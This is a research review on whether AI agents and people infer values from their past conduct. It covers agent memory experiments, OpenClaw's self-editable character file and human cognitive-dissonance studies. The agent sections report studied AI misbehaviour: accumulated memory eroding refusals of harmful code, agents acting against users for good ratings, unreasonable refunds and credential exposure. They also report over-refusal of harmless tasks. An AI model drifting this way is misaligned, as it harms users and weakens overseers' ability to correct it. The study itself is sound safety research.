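Wang and colleagues tested the design with Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on three sets of tasks. ALFWorld consists of household chores described in text, such as heating an egg and putting it on the dining table. In WebShop, the agent has to find a product that fits an instruction, and in ScienceWorld it has to solve elementary science problems. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on tasks it had not trained on. They repeated the whole procedure three times.

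On ALFWorld with Llama-4-Scout, an agent with no memory had a final success rate of 29.3 per cent. The rate was 41.6 per cent when the agent kept only trajectories, 42.7 per cent when it kept only rules, 33.3 per cent when it kept both, and 54.7 per cent when it rebuilt its rules for each task and then discarded them. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and task set, success was 53.5 per cent with trajectories, 49.0 with rules, 49.3 with both and 59.9 with rules rebuilt for each task.

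Anti-persistence scored highest in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions used Gemma. On ALFWorld, it scored 97.3 per cent, against 98.0 for Reflexion, an older method in which an agent writes comments on its own attempts. On ScienceWorld, it scored 54.1 per cent, against 56.3 for keeping both trajectories and rules. These gaps are small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

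Unlike the other designs, anti-persistence also chooses how to use its memory for each task, so its lead might have little to do with discarding rules. The researchers addressed this with a narrower comparison, running versions that also built guidance for the current task but stored it for later. Discarding the guidance worked better in all four settings they tried. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, storing it cut the success rate from 54.7 to 26.7 per cent, but with Qwen3-Coder-Next the rate fell only from 96.0 to 92.7 per cent.

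Good rules can still help. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23 per cent of the time without rules, 40 per cent with correct rules and 20 per cent with incorrect ones. But it is hard to tell which rules are good. On WebShop, an agent that relied on stored rules improved from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent when another model screened new rules before the agent stored them, but adding the screened rules to the anti-persistence agent lowered its success from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent.

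The evidence for error reproduction itself is weaker. The researchers flagged a rule as bad if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where it had retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from flagged rules were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But an agent might keep retrieving and rewriting certain rules because they apply to hard tasks, which would produce the same correlation without any inherited error.

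These results don't show that courts would do better to discard their reasons. An agent told to heat an egg either succeeds or fails, and a stored rule is useful only if it helps the agent succeed. Courts have no such measure of success, and their stated reasons are valuable partly because they bind later judges who would have preferred a different outcome.

### Agents that edit their own instructions

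Some widely available agents store rules by writing them into the instructions they read at the start of every session. OpenClaw, for example, is a program that runs an agent on a user's computer, with access to files, accounts and outside services. The agent's memory consists of text files that it can read and rewrite.

One of these files describes the agent's character. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* supplies the first version, which already contains values such as being helpful, having opinions and keeping private things private. The developers then tell the agent, "This file is yours to evolve", and ask it to update the file as it learns who it is. They also explain that it starts each session fresh and that its files are its memory.

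Other files hold what the agent has learned from its work. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent should add lessons to its operating instructions or to the description of the relevant skill, and write down its mistakes so that it doesn't repeat them. A long-term memory file contains a summary of selected events, decisions and lessons. Every few days, a scheduled task reviews the recent daily notes. Anthropic's *Memory and dreaming for self-learning agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Claude agents, in which a process called "dreaming" checks and adds to an agent's memory between sessions.

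OpenClaw's agent can change its working principles by editing its character file, without changing the record of what it did. If the agent weakened the line about privacy after a run of successful releases, it would read the weaker line in its next session as a description of who it is. The logs might still show why the line changed, but the agent would have to check them. OpenClaw's developers provide one safeguard by requiring the agent to tell the user whenever it changes the file. This gives the user a chance to object, provided the agent complies and the user pays attention.

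OpenClaw also stores inferred lessons. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, storing such lessons did worse on average than storing trajectories. Those experiments didn't include OpenClaw, and a user who corrects its files might remove many of the bad lessons.

### Whether accumulated memory makes agents less safe

An agent could get better at its work while becoming more willing to do things it should refuse. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word *misevolution* for unintended harmful changes that an agent makes to itself. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies from its past runs. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests that produced working harmful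 code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of an agent's work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the feedback it had received. They gave seven leading models these histories, followed by a new question. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, since reassurance had received good feedback before. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8 per cent of the cases, but never did so without the histories. The researchers had designed the cases to elicit this behaviour, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often it happens in normal use.

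Such a change can be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for more than fifty rounds, but its safety collapsed at round 60, just after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it associated refunds with high ratings. In Pólya's urn, a single draw that late would hardly matter, but an agent that looks for reasons behind its successes can react much more strongly to one entry. The evidence is limited, because the researchers tested this agent with only ten questions every ten rounds.

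Shao and colleagues also tried telling agents that their memories were "references", not rules, and that they must decide independently. This amounts to asking for something like the evidential reading. The instruction helped, but not enough. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, and bad decisions in the 40 cases fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

Long prompts can make models less reliable regardless of content, so the coding agent might have refused less often because it had more to read. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. The researchers let agents build up experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of the harmful web tasks before it had any experience and 51 per cent afterwards. When the researchers replaced the experience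 with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17 to 22 per cent with experience, and stayed at 17 with the extra instructions. Most of the change therefore came from the content of the memories. In a version of the experiment with a fixed memory, all seven models became less safe on all three sets of tests.

A memory of harmless tasks contains only examples of doing what someone asked, so it supports "release everything" as readily as the assistant's first entry did. Zhao and colleagues read through the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and concluded that stored procedures for completing tasks were the main cause. Retrieving more of these procedures made the agents less safe.

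The researchers then mixed in experience from harmful tasks. When that experience included refusals, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests, but they also completed fewer harmless ones, apparently because they refused too much. An inference rule that recorded why the agent had refused, as the reason model requires, might limit the excess refusals.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the risk grows as an agent's memory fills up. They stopped the agents at regular intervals, froze their memories and asked the same 40 questions each time. They counted an unsafe answer only if the same model answered safely without its memory and the unsafe content came from that memory. They kept the questions fixed because an agent's mistakes can also increase if its work gets harder. When they ran an email agent on messages from Enron, the energy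 company that collapsed in 2001, mistakes increased with or without a memory because the messages became more sensitive.

In tests using invented records from a medical practice and a university registrar, the rate of unsafe answers generally rose as the memory grew. It reached 30 to 50 per cent in designs that search widely through old material, and mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent in one that keeps only recent exchanges. These rates are higher than in ordinary use because the researchers chose questions that were likely to cause trouble. Most of the increase remained when the researchers shuffled the stored exchanges. The effect was therefore closer to what Page calls "phat dependence", in which the outcome depends on which events happened but not on their order, than to path dependence. Order mattered more in a design that arranges memories in a tree.

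Most of these failures were leaks and mix-ups. For instance, an agent might use one diabetic patient's records to answer another patient's question. That is dangerous, but it doesn't mean the agent has come to care less about privacy.

The same researchers also tested agents that follow their own notes, using OpenClaw and a similar program called SecLaw. In each of 20 tasks, the agent's memory contained a note it had written about how to do a job, and following that note carelessly would expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers left the note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens (units of text about the length of a short word) of unrelated, harmless entries. Exposure became more common in all seven combinations of model and program tested. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10 per cent (two tasks) on OpenClaw and 30 per cent (six tasks) on SecLaw. No agent pointed out the problem,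 and no attacker had touched the memory. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' experiment, this one did not separate the effect of the extra entries' content from the effect of their length.

### Skill and values

Most of these memories store whether each run succeeded, so the agents resemble the reinforcement learner more than the pure loop. From a record that it failed to heat a tomato because it wasn't holding the tomato, an agent can learn how to heat things, but not whether heating them is worthwhile. When an agent selects or deletes records based on success, the standard of success comes from outside the record.

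This also applies to some of the changes in safety. The customer-service agent learned that refunds bring high ratings, but it may have been aiming for high ratings all along. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for such problems, describes a medical assistant that stores a user's report that caffeine relieves headaches. The assistant still aims to relieve headaches, but it now has a doubtful belief about how to do it. In Zhao and colleagues' household tests, 39 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's changes from safe to unsafe came mainly from better formatting. The model's earlier answers had been too badly formed to carry out, so in those cases experience made it more competent but not necessarily more willing to act unsafely.

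The refusals are harder to explain as skill. An agent that has refused harmful requests and then refuses harmless ones has carried over a general readiness to refuse, which is at least part of what people mean by values. But its memory was distilled from both runs and feedback on them, so even in this case the agent was not learning from its conduct alone.

It is also unclear how much it matters that the record is the agent's own. People wrote the 40 histories that led models astray in Shao and colleagues' experiment, and the results were similar when agents built their own histories. The models may simply follow whatever examples they are shown. To test whether a model infers its values from its own conduct, researchers could record its choices between equally effective options, leave the outcomes out of the record, and see whether the choices carry over to new kinds of cases. They would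 then have to show the same record to a second copy of the model, labelled as another agent's work.

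## Self-perception and self-justification in people

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments on whether people's conduct changes what they value. Typically, they get people to act against an opinion they hold and then ask about that opinion, which has often shifted towards the act. Psychologists disagree about why this happens, and some of the best-known findings have not held up well in later tests.

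### Three explanations

Suppose the office assistant believes that documents should stay under their owners' control. A colleague talks her into releasing one without asking its owner, and by the next day sharing matters more to her than it did before.

According to Bem's theory of self-perception, she reasoned about her own conduct as an onlooker would. Nobody made her release the document, so she concluded that she must care about sharing. She would have concluded much less if her manager had ordered the release. The theory doesn't require her to feel bad at any point. Bem limited it to cases where a person's inner feelings are weak or ambiguous, so it applies less well to someone with firm views about confidentiality.

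Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance* starts from discomfort. The assistant believes one thing and has done another, and the mismatch bothers her. She can't undo the release, but she can feel better about it by changing her opinion, which is a form of *self-justification*. According to Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, the amount of dissonance depends on the ratio

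$\dfrac{D}{D + C}$,

where $D$ is the combined weight of the thoughts that conflict with the act and $C$ is the combined weight of those that fit it, including any threats or rewards. If her belief in owners' control has a weight of 4 and the colleague's request has a weight of 1, the ratio is 0.8. If she acts on an order with a weight of 12, it is only 0.25. Her opinion should therefore change most when the pressure was barely enough to make her act.

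She could also keep her values and change a belief about the facts. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, describes a man who eats meat against his principles and convinces himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals.

In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that rationalization gives people access to useful information in habits, instincts and social norms that they can't reason with directly. When someone invents beliefs and desires that would have made an act reasonable, and then adopts them, some of this information becomes available to reasoning. Suppose years of handling requests have made the assistant wary of vague wording, and she hesitates over a vague request without knowing why. She asks herself what would justify hesitating and concludes that vague requests are often fraudulent. She didn't reason that way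 when she hesitated, but the conclusion may be true. On this account, her conduct is evidence about the information in her habits, which she may not have known or valued before.

Cushman's argument is about the purpose of rationalization, so it predicts the effect of pressure less directly. The assistant can't learn what information her habits contain from an act her manager ordered, so a process that exists to extract that information should largely ignore such acts. All three explanations therefore suggest that attitudes will change more after a free act than after a forced one. Bem and Festinger disagree about whether the change requires discomfort. Cushman's view is compatible with either, since discomfort might trigger the search for reasons.

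### A lie for one dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith had 71 male students at Stanford University do two dull tasks. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of spools, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of the students either $1 or $20 to stand in for an absent employee and tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. The next participant was actually working for the researchers. A control group told nobody anything. An interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in then asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

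The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, +1.35 among students who received $1 and −0.05 among those who received $20. The larger payment produced the smaller change, as Festinger's theory predicted. A rival explanation was that the $1 students had worked harder at the lie and so convinced themselves. But the researchers had secretly recorded the conversations, and raters found the $20 students, if anything, slightly more convincing.

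Each average comes from only 20 students, because the researchers discarded the data of 11 others, seven who had been offered $1 and four who had been offered $20. Two of the seven had told the woman that the tasks were boring, and another had demanded her phone number so that he could explain things to her later. Students like these were probably the least likely to believe the lie, so leaving them out may have exaggerated the effect in the $1 group, where the theory predicted it.

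The result also fits Bem's theory. As Salamon and Rayhawk explain, the $1 students may have honestly concluded that they must have enjoyed the tasks, since they probably wouldn't have said so for just a dollar. Or they may have deceived themselves because they didn't want to be the kind of person who lies for a dollar. Bem supported the first reading by describing the experiment to outsiders, whose guesses about the students' attitudes followed the same pattern.

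In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested whether discomfort plays a part in attitude change by giving people a harmless pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. People told that the pill would make them tense did not shift their attitudes towards the essay, apparently because they blamed the pill for how they felt. Self-perception gives no obvious reason to expect this. In 1977 Zanna, Cooper and Russell Fazio proposed that self-perception explains what happens after acts close to a person's existing views, while dissonance explains what happens after acts the person would normally reject. The experiments were small, with an average of ten people per condition in 1974 and eight in 1977, according to *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024).

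Conduct may change as well as opinions. In a study that Salamon and Rayhawk describe, Jonathan Freedman told boys aged seven to nine that it was wrong to play with an attractive battery-operated robot. Some boys heard a severe threat or were supervised, and others heard a mild threat and were left unsupervised. Another researcher later left them with the robot and told them they could play with it. Most of the boys in the first group played with it, but most of those who had resisted it without much outside pressure still did not.

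### Small requests and large ones

Freedman and Scott Fraser ran the best-known experiment on the *foot-in-the-door* technique, in which a small request prepares someone for a larger one. *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966) reports their results for 112 residents of Palo Alto, California. They asked one group to display a three-inch sign about safe driving and another to display one about keeping California beautiful. They asked two more groups to sign a petition on one of these subjects, and asked nothing of a fifth group. Two weeks later, different researchers, who didn't know which group anyone was in, asked all the residents to allow a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front yard.

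Seventy-six per cent of the residents first asked about the small safe-driving sign agreed to the large one. Just under half agreed in each of the other three groups that had received a small request. Freedman and Fraser report that 4 of the 24 people (16.7 per cent) in the group with no earlier request agreed. Salamon and Rayhawk put that figure at 19 per cent.

Secondary accounts often say that nearly everyone agreed to the small request. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out that Freedman and Fraser never reported how many did, and that their percentages include everyone they approached, even those who refused. Including everyone was reasonable, because people who agree to a small request are probably more obliging to begin with. But it means the experiment shows the effect of being asked, whereas self-perception theory is about the effect of having agreed.

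Their other experiment comes closer to testing this. A caller asked women in Palo Alto to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list their household products. Among women who had had no earlier call, 22 per cent agreed. The figure was 28 per cent if an earlier caller had only described the organization, 33 per cent if he had asked whether they would answer a short survey but hadn't given it, and 53 per cent if he had given it. About a third of the women in the last two groups refused the survey, and none of those who refused later agreed to the visit. The jump from 33 to 53 per cent suggests that doing something matters more than promising to do it, as one would expect if people infer their attitudes from their acts. The women who refused both times may have drawn the opposite conclusion about themselves, or may just have been less obliging all along.

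If self-perception explains the sign experiment, people drew quite general conclusions about themselves, since a petition about scenery has nothing to do with road safety. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who had agreed to one request might come to see themselves as the sort who cooperate with good causes. Someone who had signed the petition could just as well have concluded that she liked scenery, which would have given her a reason to refuse an ugly sign on her lawn. Choosing between these interpretations requires a criterion, which is again the problem tsvibt raised.

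Macmillan's textbook chapter *Compliance* explains the foot-in-the-door technique by self-perception and claims that it often doubles or triples the number of people who agree. Later results have been weaker. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) describes repeats of the household-products study in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and people in general became less willing to comply over the following decade. The paper also reports that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, tend to find a small effect, and that nobody has again obtained one as large as the original. Gamian-Wilk's review, *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, still argues that changes in self-image can increase compliance, and distinguishes two versions of the technique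 that appear to work through different mechanisms.

### The test in 39 laboratories

The $1 experiment is an example of *induced compliance*, in which researchers get people to act against their attitudes and then measure whether the attitudes change. Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt rather than how much they were paid. In a typical study from 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had students write an essay in favour of banning alcohol on campus. Students who were reminded that they could decline changed their attitudes more than those who were simply told to write it. With ten students in each group, the effect size was 2.40, meaning that the difference between the groups was 2.40 times the typical spread of attitudes within a group. Effects in social psychology average about 0.4.

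Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated an improved version of this study in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and included 3,822 in the main analysis. In nearly all the laboratories, the essay was about raising tuition fees, which students strongly opposed. The experimenter told one group that writing in favour of the increase was completely voluntary, and these students agreed aloud and signed a form. A second group was given the same task but simply told to begin. A third group was also free to decline, but wrote about other policies the university should look into.

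| Average | Free to decline, essay for the policy | Told to write, essay for the policy | Free to decline, essay on other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Discomfort while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
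| Inner conflict while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The effect size was −0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), whereas two earlier meta-analyses had estimated it at 0.51 and 0.81. The result was similar when the researchers excluded students who had ignored the instructions, and it did not differ significantly between laboratories.

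Writing in favour of the policy increased students' support for it, with an effect size of 0.26. Support rose by about one point among students who wrote for the policy and by half a point among those who wrote about something else, so the essay accounts for only about half a point of the rise.

These results don't fit either Bem's or Festinger's theory well. Students who were told to write the essay should have inferred less about their attitudes from it, on Bem's theory, and felt less dissonance, on Festinger's, than students who chose to write it. Yet their attitudes changed just as much. Vaidis and colleagues think the reports of discomfort and conflict count against self-perception. This seems too strong, because Bem's theory allows for discomfort and implies only that attitudes can change without it. The discomfort also didn't seem to cause the change in attitudes. Among students who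 freely wrote for the policy, those who reported feeling worse supported it less afterwards. However, the students reported their feelings only after stating their attitudes, and a change of attitude might already have relieved the discomfort.

A simpler explanation is *self-persuasion*. These students spent up to five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees, and some may have found the reasons convincing. The third group was not looking for such reasons. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. If self-persuasion is the explanation, the experiment isn't evidence of self-inference, because the students learned something about fees rather than about themselves.

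Critics replied that the "told to write" group still felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues, several of whom had run the replication, agreed that these students felt freer than those in most earlier studies. But they found nine earlier studies in which participants who were meant to feel they had little choice had felt even freer, and the researchers who ran those studies had interpreted all nine as supporting the theory.

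Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the replication data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of what the experimenter had said. Among those who wrote for the policy, only students who reported a lot of freedom moved towards the essay's position. Both Bem and Festinger would predict this pattern, but it is only a correlation. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students who hated the idea of higher fees may have felt less free when writing for them and also been harder to persuade.

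The earlier evidence can't settle the dispute. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 previous studies of this kind and found a median of 13.5 people per condition. None reached the 86 needed to reliably detect a typical effect in social psychology. None had registered its predictions in advance, so many studies that found nothing may never have been published.

### Choices and noisy ratings

Another large body of research uses the *free-choice paradigm*, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate how much they like several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's goes down. Psychologists took this change as evidence that people justify their choices by changing their preferences.

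Chen and Risen (2010) showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the gap can appear even if preferences never change. Suppose the assistant's true liking is 6 for a blue mug and 4 for a green one, but each rating she gives is a point too high or a point too low, with equal probability. She happens to rate both at 5, so the experimenter offers her a choice between them. She picks the blue one because she likes it more. When she rates the mugs again, her errors are new, and on average she gives the blue mug 6 and the green mug 4. The gap has grown from zero to two points, although she likes both mugs as much as before.

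Chen and Risen proved that this can happen whenever ratings are imperfect and choices depend partly on preferences, under a few further conditions. They also ran experiments in which people rated the items twice before choosing. Ratings of the items that people later chose rose between the two rounds, and the choice could not have caused that rise.

The artefact also complicates comparisons between groups, because people whose ratings are noisier can show a larger gap. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* notes that most research on cultural differences in dissonance has used this paradigm, and proposes to study those differences with the data from the 39 laboratories instead.

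One corrected design compares people who choose between the two ratings with people who choose after both. If the gap is 2.5 points in the first group and 2 points in the second, choosing accounts for half a point. This may underestimate the effect, because someone who has just rated the blue mug more highly might choose it partly to be consistent. Other designs make the choice uninformative. For example, Nakamura and Kawabata decided at random which of two equally rated faces counted as the participant's choice.

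An effect remains after such corrections. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies that avoided the artefact and found an average effect size of about 0.4. This is better evidence than any single experiment, including the one with landscapes that found no significant change. It shows that choosing can change how people rate things, but not that their ratings change to relieve discomfort. People can also come to prefer options that experimenters have falsely told them they chose.

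The artefact is relevant to the evidential reading. If the assistant infers from her choice of the blue mug that she likes it more, she is right, and her choice is better evidence than her first ratings. In this case, she learns through self-perception something true about a preference she already had.

### Good acts followed by worse ones

An agent that infers its values from its conduct should behave more consistently over time. People sometimes do the opposite, which psychologists call *moral licensing*. For example, the assistant might guard confidential files carefully all week and then feel entitled to look up a colleague's salary. In a well-known 2001 experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave some people the chance to reject sexist statements. Men who had done so were later more willing to say that a stereotypically male job would suit a man better.

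Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg's 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies found an average effect size of 0.31 for moral licensing. The effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals were more likely to print positive results. In 2019 Kuper and Bott corrected for this bias in two ways. One correction made the effect much smaller and the other removed it.

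Licensing doesn't necessarily conflict with self-perception. Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms for it. Good acts may work like money in an account, which a person can later spend on a bad act. The assistant then infers nothing about herself and simply decides that she has done enough. Or good acts may work as credentials. The assistant concludes that she is someone who respects confidentiality, so when she looks up the salary, she interprets this as harmless curiosity. The inference rule has returned the principle that a theory of self-perception would predict, but the principle makes her less careful. Consistent behaviour therefore also depends on whether the decision procedure $D$ treats a principle as something to act on or as something she has already proved.

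*Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (Mullen and Monin, 2016) reviews when people tend to act consistently with their past moral behavior and when they tend to treat it as a license to behave worse. People are more likely to be consistent if they think abstractly about how a past act expresses their values, and more likely to license themselves if they think concretely about what they achieved. The assistant would be more careful after thinking "I protect people's privacy" than after thinking "I protected twelve files this week". Licensing is less likely when the second act would plainly threaten an identity the person cherishes.

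Mullen and Monin also found that many studies had no neutral comparison group. If people who recall a good deed give less to charity than people who recall a bad one, the first group may feel licensed to give less, or the second may be giving more to make amends. Researchers need a third group that recalls neither kind of deed to tell these explanations apart.

If a good act can lead to either better or worse behaviour, a theory of self-inferred values has to predict which. Mullen and Monin's conditions are a start, but they came from reviewing existing results and need testing on new data.

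### How much of human valuing is self-inferred

The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that what people do can change what they say they like, and sometimes what they do next. The corrected free-choice experiments are the best evidence for this, because choosing between two similar items gives a person few new arguments that could persuade them. There is much less evidence that people discount acts done under pressure. The classic experiments seemed to show this, but the largest test, with an average of more than a thousand students per group, did not.

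The changes were also small compared with the attitudes people already had. Students who had just written in favour of higher fees still rated them at about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 9. If they had inferred their attitudes only from their latest conduct, they would have supported the increase. This fits Bem's restriction of his theory to weak or ambiguous feelings, and it suggests that when people hold a firm view, their past conduct is at most one influence on it among several.

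The experiments also don't show how such effects add up. If each essay permanently added half a point, six essays would take a student who began at 2.14 to about the middle of the scale. But the effect might fade within a day or shrink with each repetition. Most of these studies involved a single act and measured attitudes within minutes, so they can't test tsvibt's proposal that people derive many of their values by repeatedly attributing goals to their own past behaviour throughout their lives. A proper test would have to follow people through many choices, randomly assign some of the early ones, and measure attitudes months later. It would also have to account for people who choose their acts partly to influence who they become.

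## Whether language models adjust their views to fit their earlier actions

Researchers can delete a language model's earlier answer from its context window, which they can't do with a person's memory of writing an essay. They can also leave the answer there and say that another model wrote it. These methods make it easier to find out whether a record of past conduct changes what the model does next, and why.

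Suppose the office assistant is a program that has released fifteen documents in a row, and its developer then rewrites its instructions to put confidentiality first. If it releases a sixteenth, it may just be *continuing* a pattern, since training teaches a language model to produce text that fits what came before. It may have *inferred* a goal from the releases, such as helping colleagues, and be pursuing it. Or it may be *defending* the releases by finding reasons they were right and playing down objections.

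If a program is simply continuing the earlier text, the effect should be strongest when the new request resembles the old ones, and in its simplest form it doesn't depend on who produced that text. If the program is inferring a goal, the effect should carry over to unfamiliar kinds of request. If it is inferring its own goals in particular, it should also learn less from releases that somebody ordered or that another program made. If it is defending its conduct, it should resist criticism of that conduct more than it resists the same criticism of someone else.

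### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted the induced-compliance experiment for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their first study, GPT-4o wrote one essay in each of 150 conversations. Fifty essays favoured the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, 50 opposed him, and 50 were about the normal distribution. The researchers told GPT-4o that it could freely choose a side but that one kind of essay would be more useful. They then announced an unrelated task and asked for its "true perceptions" of Putin, not based on the essay. GPT-4o rated his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic record and his vision on seven-point scales.

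Ratings of Putin shifted in the direction of the essays. They were 1.04 standard deviations above the study's average after essays for him, at the average after neutral essays, and 1.03 below it after essays against him. The effect size between essays for and against him was 3.78. Lehr and colleagues call effects this large far larger than anything in research on people, but the comparison is misleading because repeated runs of one model probably vary much less than different people do, so even a modest change of opinion can produce a huge effect size.

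In the second study, which had 900 conversations, half of the prompts offered GPT-4o the same ostensible choice as before, and the other half demanded a particular essay.

| Average rating of Putin (standard deviations) | No choice | Ostensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| After an essay for him | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| After a neutral essay | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| After an essay against him | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Effect size, for versus against | 3.229 | 4.179 |

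The gap between the top and bottom ratings was 1.76 standard deviations without a choice and 2.32 with one, so about three quarters of the shift occurred even when GPT-4o was following an order. Choice had a large effect for the favourable essays and a small one for the hostile essays, where it was not statistically significant on the numerical ratings alone. The researchers attribute this difference to the choice prompts, which tended to raise all ratings slightly and so hid part of the effect for the hostile essays. After they adjusted for this, choice amplified the shift in both directions.

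GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice, and then found them more persuasive. To check this, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how favourable they were. Controlling for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice. This is some evidence against self-persuasion, although Claude may have missed whatever made an essay persuasive to GPT-4o. The replication in 39 laboratories could not rule out self-persuasion in people.

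Lehr and colleagues accept that text about Putin in the context window could by itself push GPT-4o's later text in the same direction. They argue that this effect would be the same whether or not GPT-4o was given a choice, and conclude that the model has a "functional analog" of a human self. They don't claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

Even on their interpretation, the results look more like self-perception than dissonance, which requires a conflict between an action and an attitude. The two kinds of essay moved GPT-4o's ratings by similar amounts in opposite directions, and both kinds of essay could have conflicted with its view of Putin only if that view was close to neutral.

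The effect of choice on GPT-4o is also odd if the model is behaving like people, because the replication did not find this effect in people. GPT-4o may show it because its training data contained many descriptions of the classic experiments, which did find it.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether models act out an experiment because they have been told which one it is. In Solomon Asch's study of conformity, several people working for the experimenter give the same obviously wrong answer about the lengths of lines, and about a third of the real participants go along with them. When Bose presented this as a routine group task, the model gpt-oss-120B never went along. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model went along in 83 per cent of the critical trials, often after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either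 case.

The prompts that Lehr and colleagues describe didn't name the experiment, and Bose did not test whether a model can react to unlabelled clues. Recognition is therefore a possible but unproven explanation of the essay results. Bose also found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B. Money already spent on a project did not make the model more inclined to continue it, as it should have if the model defended past investments. However, the prompt described these projects, and the model had not chosen to invest in them.

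### Who wrote the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argue that an effect of choice can't rule out the context window as an explanation, because everything a model produces depends on the text in its window, including the words that offer a choice. Models often respond strongly to small changes in wording that mean nothing to people, and the two sets of prompts were worded differently, so an effect of choice doesn't require anything like a self.

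Their second objection rests on new experiments. They repeated the first Putin study three times, each time comparing essays that the model wrote with essays that the user supplied. One version used the chat website, another used OpenAI's programming interface, and the third put the whole exchange in a single message, with labels showing who had supposedly written each part. The ratings followed the essay in every condition, even when the user had supplied all the text.

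This shows that GPT-4o's ratings can shift even when it hasn't written anything, as continuation predicts. But Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their experiments don't explain why it mattered in the second Putin study. Their general point about wording could explain the effect of choice, but it could also explain almost any other result.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answered that they had only ever claimed that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and presented new data that they say invalidate the evidence against them.

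An experiment that varied both choice and authorship would help settle the matter. Researchers could use one fixed essay, label it as either the model's or the user's, and say that the writer had either chosen the side or been ordered to argue it. If only the essay's content matters, neither label should change the ratings. If choice matters regardless of who wrote the essay, the model may be treating voluntary essays as more sincere and therefore better evidence about Putin, or it may be reacting to the wording. If choice matters only for essays labelled as the model's own, the model is treating its own conduct differently from other people's, as theories of self-perception and dissonance would predict.

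### Sticking to an earlier answer

A related experiment has already separated a model's own words from someone else's, though on questions of fact. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then gave it advice from a made-up second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and let Gemma answer again. Gemma could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the others the letters "xx" replaced it.

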